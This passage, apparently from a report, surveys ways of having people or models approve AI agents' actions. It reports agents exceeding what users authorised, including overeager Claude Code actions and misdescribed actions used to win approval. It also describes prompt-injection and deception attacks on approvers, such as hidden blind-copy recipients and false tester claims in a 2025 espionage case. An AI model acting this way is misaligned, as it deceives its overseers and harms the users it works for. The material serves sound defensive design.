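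The gateway builds its card from the descriptor, which has to include the blind-copied address for the email to reach it. The card's title names both recipients, and a risk note gives the number of recipients. Below that, the card lists each argument with its exact value. The agent's explanation appears at the bottom in a box marked as untrusted. An approver who knows the task can see that the user never mentioned the second address. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers, and all of them approved the email when shown the agent's version but refused it when shown the card.

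If the user refuses the card, the agent could try to get approval for the original email and add the blind copy afterwards. That would change the descriptor and therefore the digest, so the gateway would refuse to send the altered email. Preventing the blind copy in this example therefore requires both trusted rendering and effect binding.

Even when the card is built from the action, the agent still chooses many of the values on it, so the card must also show any two different actions differently. Kodathala and colleagues' card puts values in quotation marks with their type, makes invisible characters visible, and lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title. It separates names chosen by the agent from the card's own labels, flags commands that contain program code, and keeps the agent's explanation collapsed until the user opens it. Most of the packages they audited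 leave all of this to the developer.

### When the agent misdescribes the action

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card more widely on the 609 AgentDojo pairs, which combine ordinary user tasks with 26 injected attacks across office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. A program acted as the agent instead of a live model. It replayed the correct steps for each task, inserted the attacker's actions before the last important step, and presented each inserted action as the step the user wanted.

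The approvers were also programs. One compared the screen with the task, while the other treated the agent's text as true whenever it appeared on the screen. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| What the screen shows | Approver that compares the screen with the task | Approver that believes the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description only | 54% | 54% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
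| Trusted card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |

For the approver that compared the screen with the task, the trusted card cut attack success from 0.54 (95% CI 0.42 to 0.65) to 0.03 (95% CI 0.00 to 0.11). This approver caught every attack that reached it on a card. The attacks that still succeeded used only actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as opening a web page.

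No person would do that well, because the approver checked each card against the gateway's own card for the correct action. Kodathala and colleagues call this method circular and treat its result as an upper bound. In a separate set of scripted attacks, they used an approver that read only the most prominent fields and sometimes overlooked a difference. False descriptions succeeded every time when this approver read agent-written text and 10% of the time when it read the card. The 10% figure depends on assumed error rates, such as a 20% chance of missing a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign.

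The benefit also depends on the approver reading the card rather than relying on the agent's explanation. For the approver that believed the agent, a trusted card that included the agent's explanation was no better than the agent's description alone. Removing the explanation from the card cut attack success from 54% to 5%. Even a screen with only the payee and amount did better than the full card with the explanation, because it contained nothing written by the agent.

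More attacks succeed with the shorter screen when the agent describes its actions honestly. With the approver that sometimes overlooked differences, 20% of attacks succeeded when the screen showed only payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. The shorter screen would not show the harmful body or extra recipient that an injected email might have.

These results suggest leaving the explanation out, but an approver may want to know why the agent thinks an action is necessary. ASU keeps the explanation available and warns that it may be false. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, take a different approach and have a server check it. The agent must put its main claims into fixed fields, such as the purpose, the tool and the expected effect. The server compares these with the proposed action and with its own records of what the user asked for. For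 an amount, it requires that

amount in the action ≤ amount in the explanation ≤ amount the user authorized

A contradiction blocks the action, and an uncertain claim sends it to a person. A correct explanation gives the agent no extra authority. In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the check let through none of the 96 serious contradictions. This shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but it is weaker evidence of how the program would perform against an attacker who knows them.

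AgentDojo's tasks also make the approver's work easier than it would be in an accounts department. The approver can check the recipient on the card against a request such as "Email the report to my boss", but cannot check an account number against "Pay the approved invoices in the shared folder", because that request does not give one. The 3% figure does not cover requests that leave out the payment details.

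### What the formal proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues also modeled ASU in Tamarin, the program they used to look for attacks on other ways of approving. In this model the attacker controls the agent completely, including every action it requests and every explanation it writes. Tamarin proved that if an action runs under an approval, the user approved that same action beforehand. The proof rests on three assumptions:

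- The user decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the person who holds the device can enroll the user's first passkey.
- The page on the phone shows the card that matches the challenge the passkey signs.

The last assumption is necessary because a passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so the user sees only what the page shows. The agent cannot change that page, but an attacker who took over the gateway's website could show one action and obtain a signature for another. This is essentially what happened at Bybit, where the attackers controlled the software that displayed the transaction. The proof does not cover such an attacker.

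Some of the results need fewer assumptions.

| What Tamarin proved | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None of the three |
| The user's phone signed the action that ran | Only the device holder can enroll the first passkey |
| The user approved the action that ran | All three |

The difference between the last two rows matters in a dispute. The signature proves only that the phone signed a particular payment. To conclude that the user knew what the payment was, an auditor must also accept that the page showed accurate information and that the user relied on the card.

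Tamarin found an attack whenever Kodathala and colleagues dropped one of the assumptions. Without the assumption that the user reads the card, for example, the agent can claim to be sending 5 to Alice while the action pays 500 to the attacker. A user who relies on the agent's explanation approves, and the phone produces a valid signature for the payment of 500.

The proof applies to a simplified model of the design, not to the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement the gateway. An error in that code could still let an attack through, although the researchers also tested the running gateway. The proof also assumes the gateway is trustworthy, so it does not apply if an attacker controls the gateway.

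### Approval cards in a web browser

An agent that uses a browser makes trusted rendering harder. It clicks a button, and the web page determines what the click does. Whoever wrote the page also chose the button's label, so a card that repeats the label may be wrong. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser with a five-part defense:

1. **Labels for the source of text.** The browser marks everything that comes from a web page, so that the agent and the risk check can distinguish it from the user's instruction.
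2. **A description of the actual action.** Before a click that could send, pay or delete something, trusted code inspects the form behind the button. It reads the destination, the recipient, the amount and any file to be uploaded.
3. **A card outside the page.** The browser displays these details in its own interface, which the page cannot alter. The default choice is to refuse.
4. **A risk check.** The browser warns the user if the instruction did not mention the outside recipient or the amount, or if the user had asked only for information.
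5. **A check at the moment of sending.** The browser compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with those the user approved, and stops the request if they differ.

The last part serves the same purpose as effect binding. ASU's gateway can execute its own stored copy of an action, but in a browser the page can change the form after the user approves it, so the browser has to check what it is about to send. Unlike ASU, the card doesn't use a second device or a signature, so it offers no protection if someone takes over the browser or the computer.

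Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios, 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. They ran 293 trials with five models, mostly gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind today's best models. They counted an attack as successful only if the server received the harmful request.

Without any confirmation, attacks succeeded in 78% of trials, ranging from 68% to 100% depending on the model, though the model at 100% had only seven trials in this comparison. An ordinary confirmation, with a summary taken from the page's own label, reduced the overall rate only to 72%. The card reduced it to 0%. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any confirmation, so the card had little to do with most of the failures on legitimate tasks. Attack success stayed at 0% when the source labels were switched off, which suggests that the other parts provided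 the protection.

A simulated approver made all the decisions, and with the card it refused every action that the browser had marked as high risk. The 0% result therefore shows that the risk check recognized the attacks in the test, but not that a person would have noticed anything wrong. The same team wrote the risk check and the scenarios.

The legitimate tasks also favored the card. In each, either the action had no outside recipient or the user had supplied the recipient or amount. A user who tells an agent to pay the approved invoices in a folder supplies neither. Under the published rule, the browser would mark all of those payments as high risk, and the simulated approver would refuse the genuine invoices along with the forged one. A real approver would have to tell them apart without help from the warning, since it would appear on all of them.

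### Coding agents and commands that are hard to describe

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents and calls it consent integrity. The idea comes from the "what you see is what you sign" requirement for digital signatures. Weng requires trusted rendering, effect binding and an approval channel that the agent can neither alter nor answer. The description must also include every fact that matters for security, such as whether the command deletes files or sends data over the network.

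Researchers at the security company Checkmarx have shown that coding agents' approval screens can mislead users. According to Weng, the vendors the researchers informed considered this outside the threats their products were meant to handle.

The condition about security-relevant facts is especially hard to meet for coding agents. A person can tell what a payment will do from the account number and amount, but a command may start a script that starts another program, and no software can work out the effect in every case. Weng's solution is to mark such a command as uninspectable and ask the user, so that the system never presents it as safe just because it found no problem.

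Weng tested a prototype on 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalog of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90.0% of them, but about two-thirds of those warnings were only notices that the prototype could not inspect the command. The remaining 10.0% passed without a warning, and all of them used programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools.

The prototype marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal commands as uninspectable, mostly because their programs were not on the trusted list. A longer list would reduce these warnings but let more misuse through. A user who sees the same warning on nearly every command has little reason to read it.

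The prototype implements only part of the definition. It analyzes commands, writes the descriptions and binds approvals to actions, but Weng assumes that the approval channel is protected and that the agent cannot act without going through the system. If these assumptions fail, an agent could alter the approval screen or bypass it.

### When the effect depends on more than the call

The effect of a call can change after the user approves it, even if the call itself does not. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (Zhang, 2026) calls this stale consent. For example, a user might approve an email to a mailing list with six members, and someone might add a seventh before the agent sends it. The arguments have not changed, so their digest still matches, but the email now reaches someone the user did not know about. A short expiry time reduces this risk. To remove it, the gateway would have to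 resolve the list to individual addresses before showing the card, and then send the email only to those addresses.

An accurate card for one action also cannot show that the action completes a forbidden workflow, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, a user who has forbidden the agent to share customer data might approve copying a customer list into a report and, an hour later, emailing that report to a contractor. Both cards would be accurate, but the second might show only the report's name and the contractor's address.

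## Requiring a second approver

An approver can miss a problem even when the screen shows the action accurately, and the employee who gave the agent its task may be trying to steal from the company. Dual authorization guards against both risks, as long as no one person can both prepare and release an action.

On a bank's website, one employee enters a payment, which the site holds as pending. A second employee logs in with separate credentials, reviews the payment and releases it. The site must block employees from releasing payments they entered themselves, even if they are allowed to release other people's. If the second employee changes the account number, someone else has to approve the payment again, since otherwise one person would have both chosen the payee and sent the money.

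NIST includes dual authorization as AC-3(2) in SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls. An organization decides which privileged commands or other actions the control covers, and its systems must require approval from two authorized people for each one. NIST suggests rotating approval duty among staff to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of delay where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

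Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a two-person check only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd, so it doesn't cover an agent that pays invoices. An organization may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate.

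### Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that holds buyers' money until a property sale closes, lost $440,000 after declining dual control. Wollman (2014) describes the case in an opinion for a federal appeals court, *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*. Its bank protected online accounts with passwords and software that recognized each employee's computer. The bank also offered daily transfer limits and dual control. Choice declined both and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk of going without dual control.

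In November 2009, a manager at Choice read about criminals who used a virus to steal banking passwords, and asked the bank whether it could block foreign transfers. The bank could not, and again recommended dual control, because a hacker with one employee's login could not then send a wire. The manager declined, writing that one colleague was often alone in the office and that it would be really tough "unless we all shared pass words".

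Four months later, thieves used a virus to obtain an employee's password and imitate the employee's computer, then wired the money to Cyprus. The court ruled that Choice had to bear the loss and was not persuaded by the manager's objection. The colleague he named had no authority to send wires, and the two employees who had it both worked full time. One could prepare a payment in the morning and the other could release it in the afternoon, so they did not need to be present together. Choice could also have authorized more people to send wires.

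According to Wollman, dual control would have forced the thieves to obtain a second, independent set of credentials, and two employees of one company seldom fall for the same scam. A failed attempt would also have left a pending payment that nobody recognized. Both benefits depend on keeping the two logins separate. A company that gives its agent two employees' logins so that payments can go out overnight has in effect shared the passwords, and the agent would appear to the bank as two users.

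### Dividing the work between people and agents

In the simplest arrangement, the agent prepares an action and a person releases it. Although this resembles dual authorization, only one person's judgment protects against a harmful action, because an attacker may have shaped what the agent prepared. A real two-person rule requires two people to approve the agent's action.

Another arrangement stops the person who set the task from approving the result. GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, applies this to its coding agent, Copilot. Copilot submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count toward the number a repository requires. Without this rule, a programmer who needs a colleague's approval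 could avoid asking for it by having Copilot write the code.

A drawback of the rule is that it excludes the person who knows best what the agent was supposed to do. Someone who asked the agent to send a report to their boss would recognize an extra recipient as wrong, but a colleague might assume it was intended. For serious actions, a company could ask the requester whether the action matches the request and the colleague whether the request was proper.

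GitHub has also made it easier to skip human approval. Automated workflows that run on Copilot's changes, and may have access to passwords, normally wait for a person to approve them, but GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this step. Since September, a repository can also count Copilot's review as one of its required approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This feature is in public preview and off by default, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can also review changes written by Copilot's agent. If a repository accepted such a review as its only required approval, the same product would have written and approved the code.

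The second approver also needs enough authority of their own. *ADR-133* (2026), a design decision from an open-source project for the TYPO3 web publishing system, describes a gap in the project's earlier design. An employee with permission to approve agents' actions could approve one that only an administrator may perform, and the agent would then carry it out with the privileges of whoever had started the task. The project now lets people approve only actions they could have performed themselves.

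For irreversible or costly actions, some systems require a quorum, a minimum number of approvers from a larger group. Microsoft (2026) includes quorums in its open-source toolkit for governing agents, and AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests several reviewers as one option for payments, deletions and external messages. AWS also recommends a time limit, after which the system sends the request to someone else or blocks the action. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), one company's draft rather than a standard, proposes a format in which each signature covers the exact action and the approvers and their keys must all be different.

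The program that counts the signatures must detect when one person signs twice. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a program with three registered signers. The program refused requests with too few signatures and requests that counted one signer's key twice, with no false acceptances in 1,000 trials. The trials confirm that the program follows its rule, but they cannot confirm that two keys belong to two people, which depends on how the company enrolled the signers.

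### Splitting a signing key

Threshold signing enforces a quorum through cryptography. It divides a private key into shares held in different places, and a set number of holders must cooperate to sign, which they can do without assembling the whole key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a setup where the agent prepares a transaction and contributes one share, and the user's phone must add another. An attacker who takes over the agent's computer gets only one share and cannot sign. A policy service can also hold a required share and withhold it from payments over a limit.

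The agent must not have access to the secret shares used for signing. KITA, a threshold-signing design for agents by Zheng and Zhang (2026), requires that no share ever enter the language model's own process, as *Approval Laundering* (2026) explains.

*ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) points out that a valid threshold signature shows that enough key shares were used, but not that the organization authorized the transaction. The signature also does not prove that two people agreed, because a user's phone may add its share automatically, without the user approving anything. Conversely, two officers could approve a payment that is then signed with a single ordinary key. A company that wants protection against both stolen keys and bad decisions needs both threshold signatures and a second approver.

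### How much a second approver helps

Let *m* be the share of bad requests that each approver misses. If the two approvers' mistakes are unrelated, both miss a bad request with probability *m*². In practice, their mistakes are often related. The correlation *r* measures how closely, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for approvers who always miss the same requests:

P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

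The second term is the covariance of the two approvers' mistakes. Each approver either misses a request or doesn't, so the variance is *m*(1 − *m*). Multiplying this by *r* gives the covariance.

Suppose each approver misses 24.2% of bad requests and refuses 14.2% of good ones, the error rates from one study of human reviewers. The table shows the effect of different rules, assuming *r* is the same for both kinds of mistake.

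| Rule | Bad requests that go through | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| Both must approve, *r* = 0 | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| Both must approve, *r* = 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Either may approve, *r* = 0 | 42.5% | 2.0% |

The last row describes a system in which an agent can take a refused request to another approver. Adding approvers then makes the system less safe, so a refusal from any approver has to block the request.

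The rarer bad requests are, the more good requests a second approver refuses for each bad one stopped. Out of 1,000 requests, ten of them bad, a single approver would let through two or three bad requests and refuse about 141 good ones. Two independent approvers would let through fewer than one bad request on average, but refuse about 261 good ones. Adding the second approver would therefore stop roughly two more bad actions and 120 more legitimate ones, which may be worthwhile for large payments but hardly for routine emails.

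No one can look up *r* in advance, and an attacker can raise it by compromising something that every approver relies on, as happened at Bybit. Two employees who check a forged invoice against the same altered supplier record will tend to make the same mistake. A company can lower *r* by giving approvers different evidence, such as having one compare the payment with the purchase order while the other calls the supplier. Hiding the first approver's decision until the second has decided also helps.

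### Language models as the second approver

A language model can review a request at any hour and does not get bored. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 models from nine vendors judge the blind-copied email, including recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The full test had 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The models saw the user's task with either the agent's description or the trusted card.

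The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card, and every model did better with the card. When an agent hid an extra recipient, lied about the action or pushed harmful text off the screen, the models caught none of the attacks from the description, which showed no sign of them, but caught all of them from the card. Their lowest rate with the card was 88%, for attacks in which the agent had visibly replaced a value with another plausible one.

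The models refused none of the harmless requests when they read the description, but 16% when they read the card. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real message bodies, and the models objected to sending a placeholder instead of the report the user wanted. Without those refusals, the refusal rate would have been about 2%. The catch rate on the card would still be 92% even if every caught attack where a model mentioned the placeholder were counted as a miss.

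Like the AgentDojo results, this provides little evidence about an invoice with a forged account number. The researchers also wrote a small, fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who could try many wordings against one model might succeed more often.

Asking the same model twice adds little. Kodathala and colleagues sampled each model three times with some randomness, and for every model the three answers agreed on at least 91% of the items, so *r* in the formula is high. A different model might make different mistakes, although two models trained on similar data could still share some.

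It also matters whether the reviewer can only refuse an action or can replace the agent's decision with its own. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested reviewers that could replace decisions, using two models in two artificial settings. The reviewers sometimes corrected the agent and sometimes replaced right decisions with wrong ones. Giving them an explicit menu of actions ended the harmful changes for only one model, which then also passed up useful corrections. A reviewer that can only refuse may block good actions, but it cannot introduce a new payee.

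Microsoft's design for approving agent actions, ADR 0030, does not count a language model's output as human approval. A model can advise, but when Kodathala and colleagues tried to use its advice to complete a step reserved for a person, the software blocked the attempt. The same software let them open 50 approval requests at once, because the design leaves limits on the number of requests to the company that installs the software.

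### Automated approval in Claude Code

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has gone the other way with its coding agent, Claude Code. In what it calls auto mode, a model decides whether most risky actions may proceed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version:

1. Actions that only read files or search text go ahead without review, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and reverse later.
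2. A model checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking.
3. If the quick check blocks an action, the model looks at it again and reasons at length. The action proceeds if this longer review clears it.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user, or stops if no user is present.

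Anthropic's reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Instructions planted in a file therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, and the agent cannot argue for its plan. AWS, by contrast, wants human reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, because the action alone may give them too little to judge. Withholding the reasoning also hides where a value came from, and Anthropic accepts that its reviewer cannot tell, for example, whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

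| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 simulated attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check and longer review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions are real cases in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorized. The longer review makes the system far less disruptive but more likely to miss such actions, because it can only overturn a block. An action proceeds if either check allows it, which is the opposite of dual authorization. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

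In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but thought the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR", which does not authorize overwriting the project's history. Deciding what someone has authorized seems harder for the model than recognizing a destructive command.

An independent test focused on this difficulty produced much worse results. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 scenarios in which the user's instructions left the limits of the task unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some of the actions that went too far were of a kind that auto mode never sends to the reviewing model, but it still missed 70.3% of those it does send.

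Anthropic has since given the reviewing model more information, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the model's miss rate on simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). None of 720 prompt injection attempts by another outside company succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The reviewing model contributed little to that result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with no approval step.

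Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

The published counts also show that requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers allowed. Their mistakes were almost unrelated, with an *r* of about 0.09, but the testers missed too many commands to add much protection. A human second approver is worth having only if that person examines the request, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

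### Approvals passed on by another agent

Agents often give part of a task to other agents, which can mistake an instruction for one the user approved. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up old files, and the agent tells a second agent to delete a shared folder. The second agent receives that instruction where a user's request would normally be, so it looks fully authorized. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks a task when one agent hands it to another, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the work comes back, in case something the second agent read has misled it, but this second check only adds a warning.

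Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, says that when an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, not as the approval itself. Passing an approval down a chain of agents cannot give anyone more authority. Claude should also check important approvals against other information, particularly when an action could be harmful or irreversible.

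A model may not reliably follow a rule that requires a second approver. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a Llama model acted on 98.3% of unsigned claims of authority and, in a separate test, on 54.2% of invalid proofs. In another test, the setup gave a Llama model proof of approval only when enough signers had signed. While the attacker controlled too few signers, every genuine request went through and no false request did. Once the attacker controlled enough signers, every false request went through.

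The program that carries out the action should therefore check the signatures itself. Any number of agents can then pass the approval along, because none of them can alter it without making it invalid.

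## Checking a claim of authority without asking a person

A program can settle some claims by checking a record, without interrupting anyone. The person making the claim must not be able to change that record, and the claim usually has to be narrowed to a question the program can answer from it. For example, "We own this website" becomes "Can this customer edit the domain's settings?", and "This account belongs to the supplier" becomes "Does the bank hold this account under the supplier's name?"

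Sometimes the program also has to connect the record to the person making the claim. Someone who claims to be a licensed security tester could give the name and license number of a real one. A public register would show that the tester exists, but not that the tester is the person asking. A signature made with a key listed in the register would show both.

The gateway should do the lookup itself, for the same reason that an agent should not place its own callbacks.

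### Proving control of a website

A penetration test is a simulated attack that looks for security weaknesses. AWS sells an AI agent, Security Agent, that runs these tests autonomously. The same test on a stranger's website would be a real attack, so the agent only tests domains that the customer has verified. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* gives these steps for verification through DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names:

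1. The customer enters a domain, such as example.com, and chooses the DNS method.
2. AWS generates a value for the customer to publish.
3. The customer adds it to the domain's DNS settings as a TXT record, which is a plain text entry.
4. The customer selects "Verify", and AWS checks for the record.

Alternatively, the customer can put a unique token in a file at a fixed address on the web server, and AWS requests the file and checks the token. For a site on a private network, AWS checks only that the domain name resolves to a private address. This check keeps the test away from public websites but does not show who owns the site.

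Anyone can write a convincing message about owning a bank's website, but few people can add a new record to that bank's DNS. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* and Pensar's *Verifying Domains*, from two other companies that sell security testing, treat similar proofs as authorization for a test. Strictly speaking, the proof shows only that someone was able to edit the DNS settings or the website, which leaves several gaps:

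- **Hijacked domains.** A criminal who steals the login for a company's DNS account can add the record. An intruder who can already write files to the web server can pass the file check.
- **Employees without authority.** A web developer may be able to edit the DNS settings but have no right to order an attack on the company's systems.
- **Shared hosting.** Many small websites share a server with strangers. The owner of one site can verify its domain, but a test that overloads the server will also affect the others.
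- **Subdomains.** Verifying example.com with either method also covers every name under it, such as shop.example.com. The company may have pointed that name at an outside provider's computers, and the provider may not have agreed to a test.
- **Redirected domains.** An attacker could verify a domain of their own and then point it at a victim's server. A testing service needs a separate safeguard against this, because the DNS record would be genuine.

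An agent may also be able to create the record. If the customer manages the domain through the same AWS account, AWS can create it after one click, so the proof depends entirely on who can use that account. If the company has given another agent access to the account, a planted instruction could lead that agent to verify the domain and start a test.

### Attackers who claimed to be testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which an agent had only the user's word to go on. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They also divided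 the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The false story worked like context planted to make a request look legitimate. The sustained activity eventually exposed the group.

A program could have separately checked two claims in the story: that the operators worked for security firms, and that the targets had agreed to a test. Domain verification would have been a good way to check the second, because the group could not have added DNS records for 30 organizations without first breaking into those organizations or their DNS providers.

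However, domain verification is harder to enforce for a general coding agent than for a testing service. AWS runs its own tests and can restrict them to verified domains, but Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer. An attacker can control which server a domain name leads to there, so a verified name in a command would not prove much about the target.

### Vetting users in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI check claims about who the user is. Their standard models block some cybersecurity work, but both companies relax these restrictions for approved users. They grant approval to an account or organization, so a user cannot obtain it by telling the model they are authorized.

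In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small group of selected organizations that secure critical software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). By June, about 200 organizations had access (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants identify themselves and their organization, describe their security work and attest that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access in depth. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must also link their cloud account, for example by running a command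 in it. This proves that they control the account, much as adding a DNS record proves control of a domain.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI says individuals can apply only for Blue. They must pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires them to register a physical security key holding a passkey that can't be copied to another device. This makes it harder to steal an approved user's account, although an agent already working in a signed-in session would not need the key.

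A group like the one in 2025 would now need a convincing front company, a stolen account or an accomplice at an approved organization to get the relaxed restrictions. That is much harder than typing a false job description. But the group could still try its old method on the standard models, whose safeguards would have to detect the attack from a series of ordinary-looking tasks.

Vetting also does not show that a target has agreed to a test. OpenAI tells approved users that Daybreak does not authorize activity on systems they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. A genuine security firm could still attack the wrong company, by mistake or on purpose. Checking both claims would require an approved account and proof of control over each target.

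Developers can also limit what users can get from a model, so that less depends on who the users are. Since August, some customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code for vulnerabilities. They receive a list of findings and suggested fixes, but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. The findings would still help an attacker who had obtained someone else's code, so it matters whether the customer owns the code.

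### Matching a payee's name to an account

Much bank transfer fraud succeeds even when the bank verifies the payer's identity, because the criminal often deceives the real payer. Such deception accounted for more than half the value of transfer fraud across the European Economic Area, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Banks in the UK and the EU therefore also check the payee.

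The UK's Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce name checking, called Confirmation of Payee, and they had largely done so by July 2020. An EU rule has required a similar check since October 9, 2025, as Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* notes. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains how the EU version works. The payer starts a transfer, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account number belong together. There are four possible answers:

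- The name matches.
- The name is close, in which case the payer sees the name on the account.
- The name does not match.
- The bank cannot check.

The payer sees the result before the transfer goes ahead and can still decide to pay.

Suppose the forged invoice for $48,000 gives the supplier's real name and the criminal's account number, and the payment goes through banks that offer this check. The check should return "no match", and a gateway could then hold the payment without asking anyone. The gateway has to take the supplier's name from the company's own records. If it used the name on the invoice, the criminal could write that the supplier now collects payments through another firm and give the name on the criminal's account, which would then match.

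The gateway itself also has to act on the bank's answer, rather than leave the agent to interpret it. Criminals in the UK have persuaded people to pay despite a "no match" by claiming that a new "safe" account cannot produce a match yet. A criminal could make the same claim to an agent in a note in the invoice folder. The gateway should also hold payments when the bank cannot check the name, since otherwise a criminal could avoid the check by using an account at a bank that does not answer.

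### Measured effects on fraud

The clearest benefit of name checking has been fewer mistakes. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) analyzed data from the six banking groups and found that accidental payments to the wrong account fell as the banks introduced the service in 2020.

The effect on fraud was less clear. Scams of the kind the check should prevent kept increasing in 2020, when the pandemic was also changing how people paid and how criminals worked. The regulator thought the increase would probably have been larger without the check, but could not measure by how much.

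Criminals also appear to have moved to accounts that banks could not check. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, victims of these scams sent less money to banks and payment firms with name checking and more to those without it. Firms outside the service came to receive more of the scam payments than the six banking groups, even though those groups are far larger. Other victims paid into mule accounts, which people hold on behalf of criminals. The criminals had given these victims the account holder's real name, so the check returned a match.

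Name checking now covers more than 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. That leaves few unchecked UK accounts for criminals to use. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of scams on this system was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. It evaluated policies other than name checking, and attributed the fall at least partly to a rule that makes banks reimburse victims.

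In Italy, the fraud rate for instant transfers in the second half of 2025 was 53% lower than a year earlier, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Payments*. The Bank of Italy attributes the fall to measures banks took under the EU's instant payment rules, including name checking. But the rate was 38% lower than in the first half of 2025, so it had already fallen by about a quarter before the half-year in which name checking became mandatory. The check was mandatory for less than half of that period.

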